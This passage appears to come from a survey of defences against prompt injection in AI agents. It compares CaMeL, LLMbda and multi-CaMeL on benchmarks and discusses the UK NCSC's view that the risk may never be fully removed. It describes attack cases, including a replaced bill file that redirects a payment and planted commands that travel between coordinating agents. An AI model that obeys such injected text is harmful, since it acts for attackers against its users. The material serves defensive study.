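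They tested an agent written in this language on AgentDojo's banking tasks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs a tool that the user's task would never call, so separating the plan from the data should be enough to stop the attack. Stopping the other 47 also requires the labels. With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 75% of the tasks when there was no attack. CaMeL completed 67% without its policies and 38% with them. With only 16 different tasks, the agent's lead over CaMeL without policies could be due to chance.

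Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs, both with the same task and attack. The user had asked the agent to pay a bill as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent could use this untrusted data because its plan endorsed it. Without that endorsement, both the attack and the user's task would fail. Rules about where data came from can't solve this case, because the user wanted the agent to follow the file and only the file's content shows that something is wrong. CaMeL's developers found the same case in their own tests and excluded it from the attacks they set out to stop. A security claim for such an agent would have to state that exclusion.

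The guarantee also doesn't extend automatically from one agent to several. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' experiments, a coordinating agent passed text derived from a tool output to a second agent as part of its instructions. The second agent treated the whole message as coming from its user, so a planted command could change its plan, even though each agent ran CaMeL correctly. The researchers prove that, under mild assumptions, any such hierarchy with at least one untrusted tool has this weakness. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately, and its interpreter prevents them from being mixed.

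| Defence | Attack success, average of five models | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | 36.1% | 24.6% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With 949 trials per model, the zeros in the last row would alone support only an upper limit of 0.4% for each model. The stronger evidence is the argument that untrusted text never reaches the model that writes the plan. The trials mainly test whether the software meets the argument's assumptions.

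The routes differ most in which inputs they cover:

| Route | What it guarantees | For which inputs | Scale so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues' compact proofs | A minimum accuracy | An average over all inputs | One-layer models of a toy task |
| Ladner and Althoff's certificates | A maximum error in the network used as an explanation | Every combination of given synonyms | Single layers of small language models |
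| CaMeL and multi-CaMeL | Untrusted text adds no tool calls to the plan | Any text | Agents running leading models |
| LLMbda | Untrusted data affects trusted results only where the program endorses it | Any text | Banking agents running current large models |

The guarantees of CaMeL and LLMbda hold for any text because they don't depend on how the model reads it. For the same reason, they don't cover false summaries, misleading values or files that the user has chosen to trust. Activation monitors might help with these. There, too, a monitor would lower the risk, and researchers would have to measure by how much, using attackers who know about the monitor.

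### The UK's position

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that anyone will eliminate prompt injection. It set out this view in a post by David C, which Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* dates to 8 December 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the post as saying it is "very possible" that such attacks "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. The magazine adds that detection and training are "doomed to failure", which is a stronger claim than the one it quotes. The NCSC's statement is a judgement about the technology and is not backed by a proof of impossibility.

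In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the NCSC lists common approaches to defence, including detecting attacks, training models to rank instructions above data, and marking which text is data. It argues that all of them try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". The same reasoning applies to most of the defences that interpretability offers. ASIDE is a partial counterexample because it builds the distinction into the model's vectors, but attacks on ASIDE models still succeed.

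The NCSC prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them, as when a stranger's email gets an AI assistant to forward the user's mail. On this view, a developer should expect the model to be confused and limit what it can do. The Record quotes David C as calling prompt injection a "residual risk" that no product can fully remove and that organisations have to manage through design, construction and operation. For some uses, that may mean not deploying a language model at all.

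David C also mentions one proposed solution whose author conceded that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". How much CaMeL limits an agent depends on the model. On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks for teams of agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that running CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drop was 13.4 points, and multi-CaMeL increased it by less than one point. Those agents ran without policies on where data may go. Adding such policies nearly halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed in the banking tests, so the drop would probably be larger for an assistant that must also protect its user's data.
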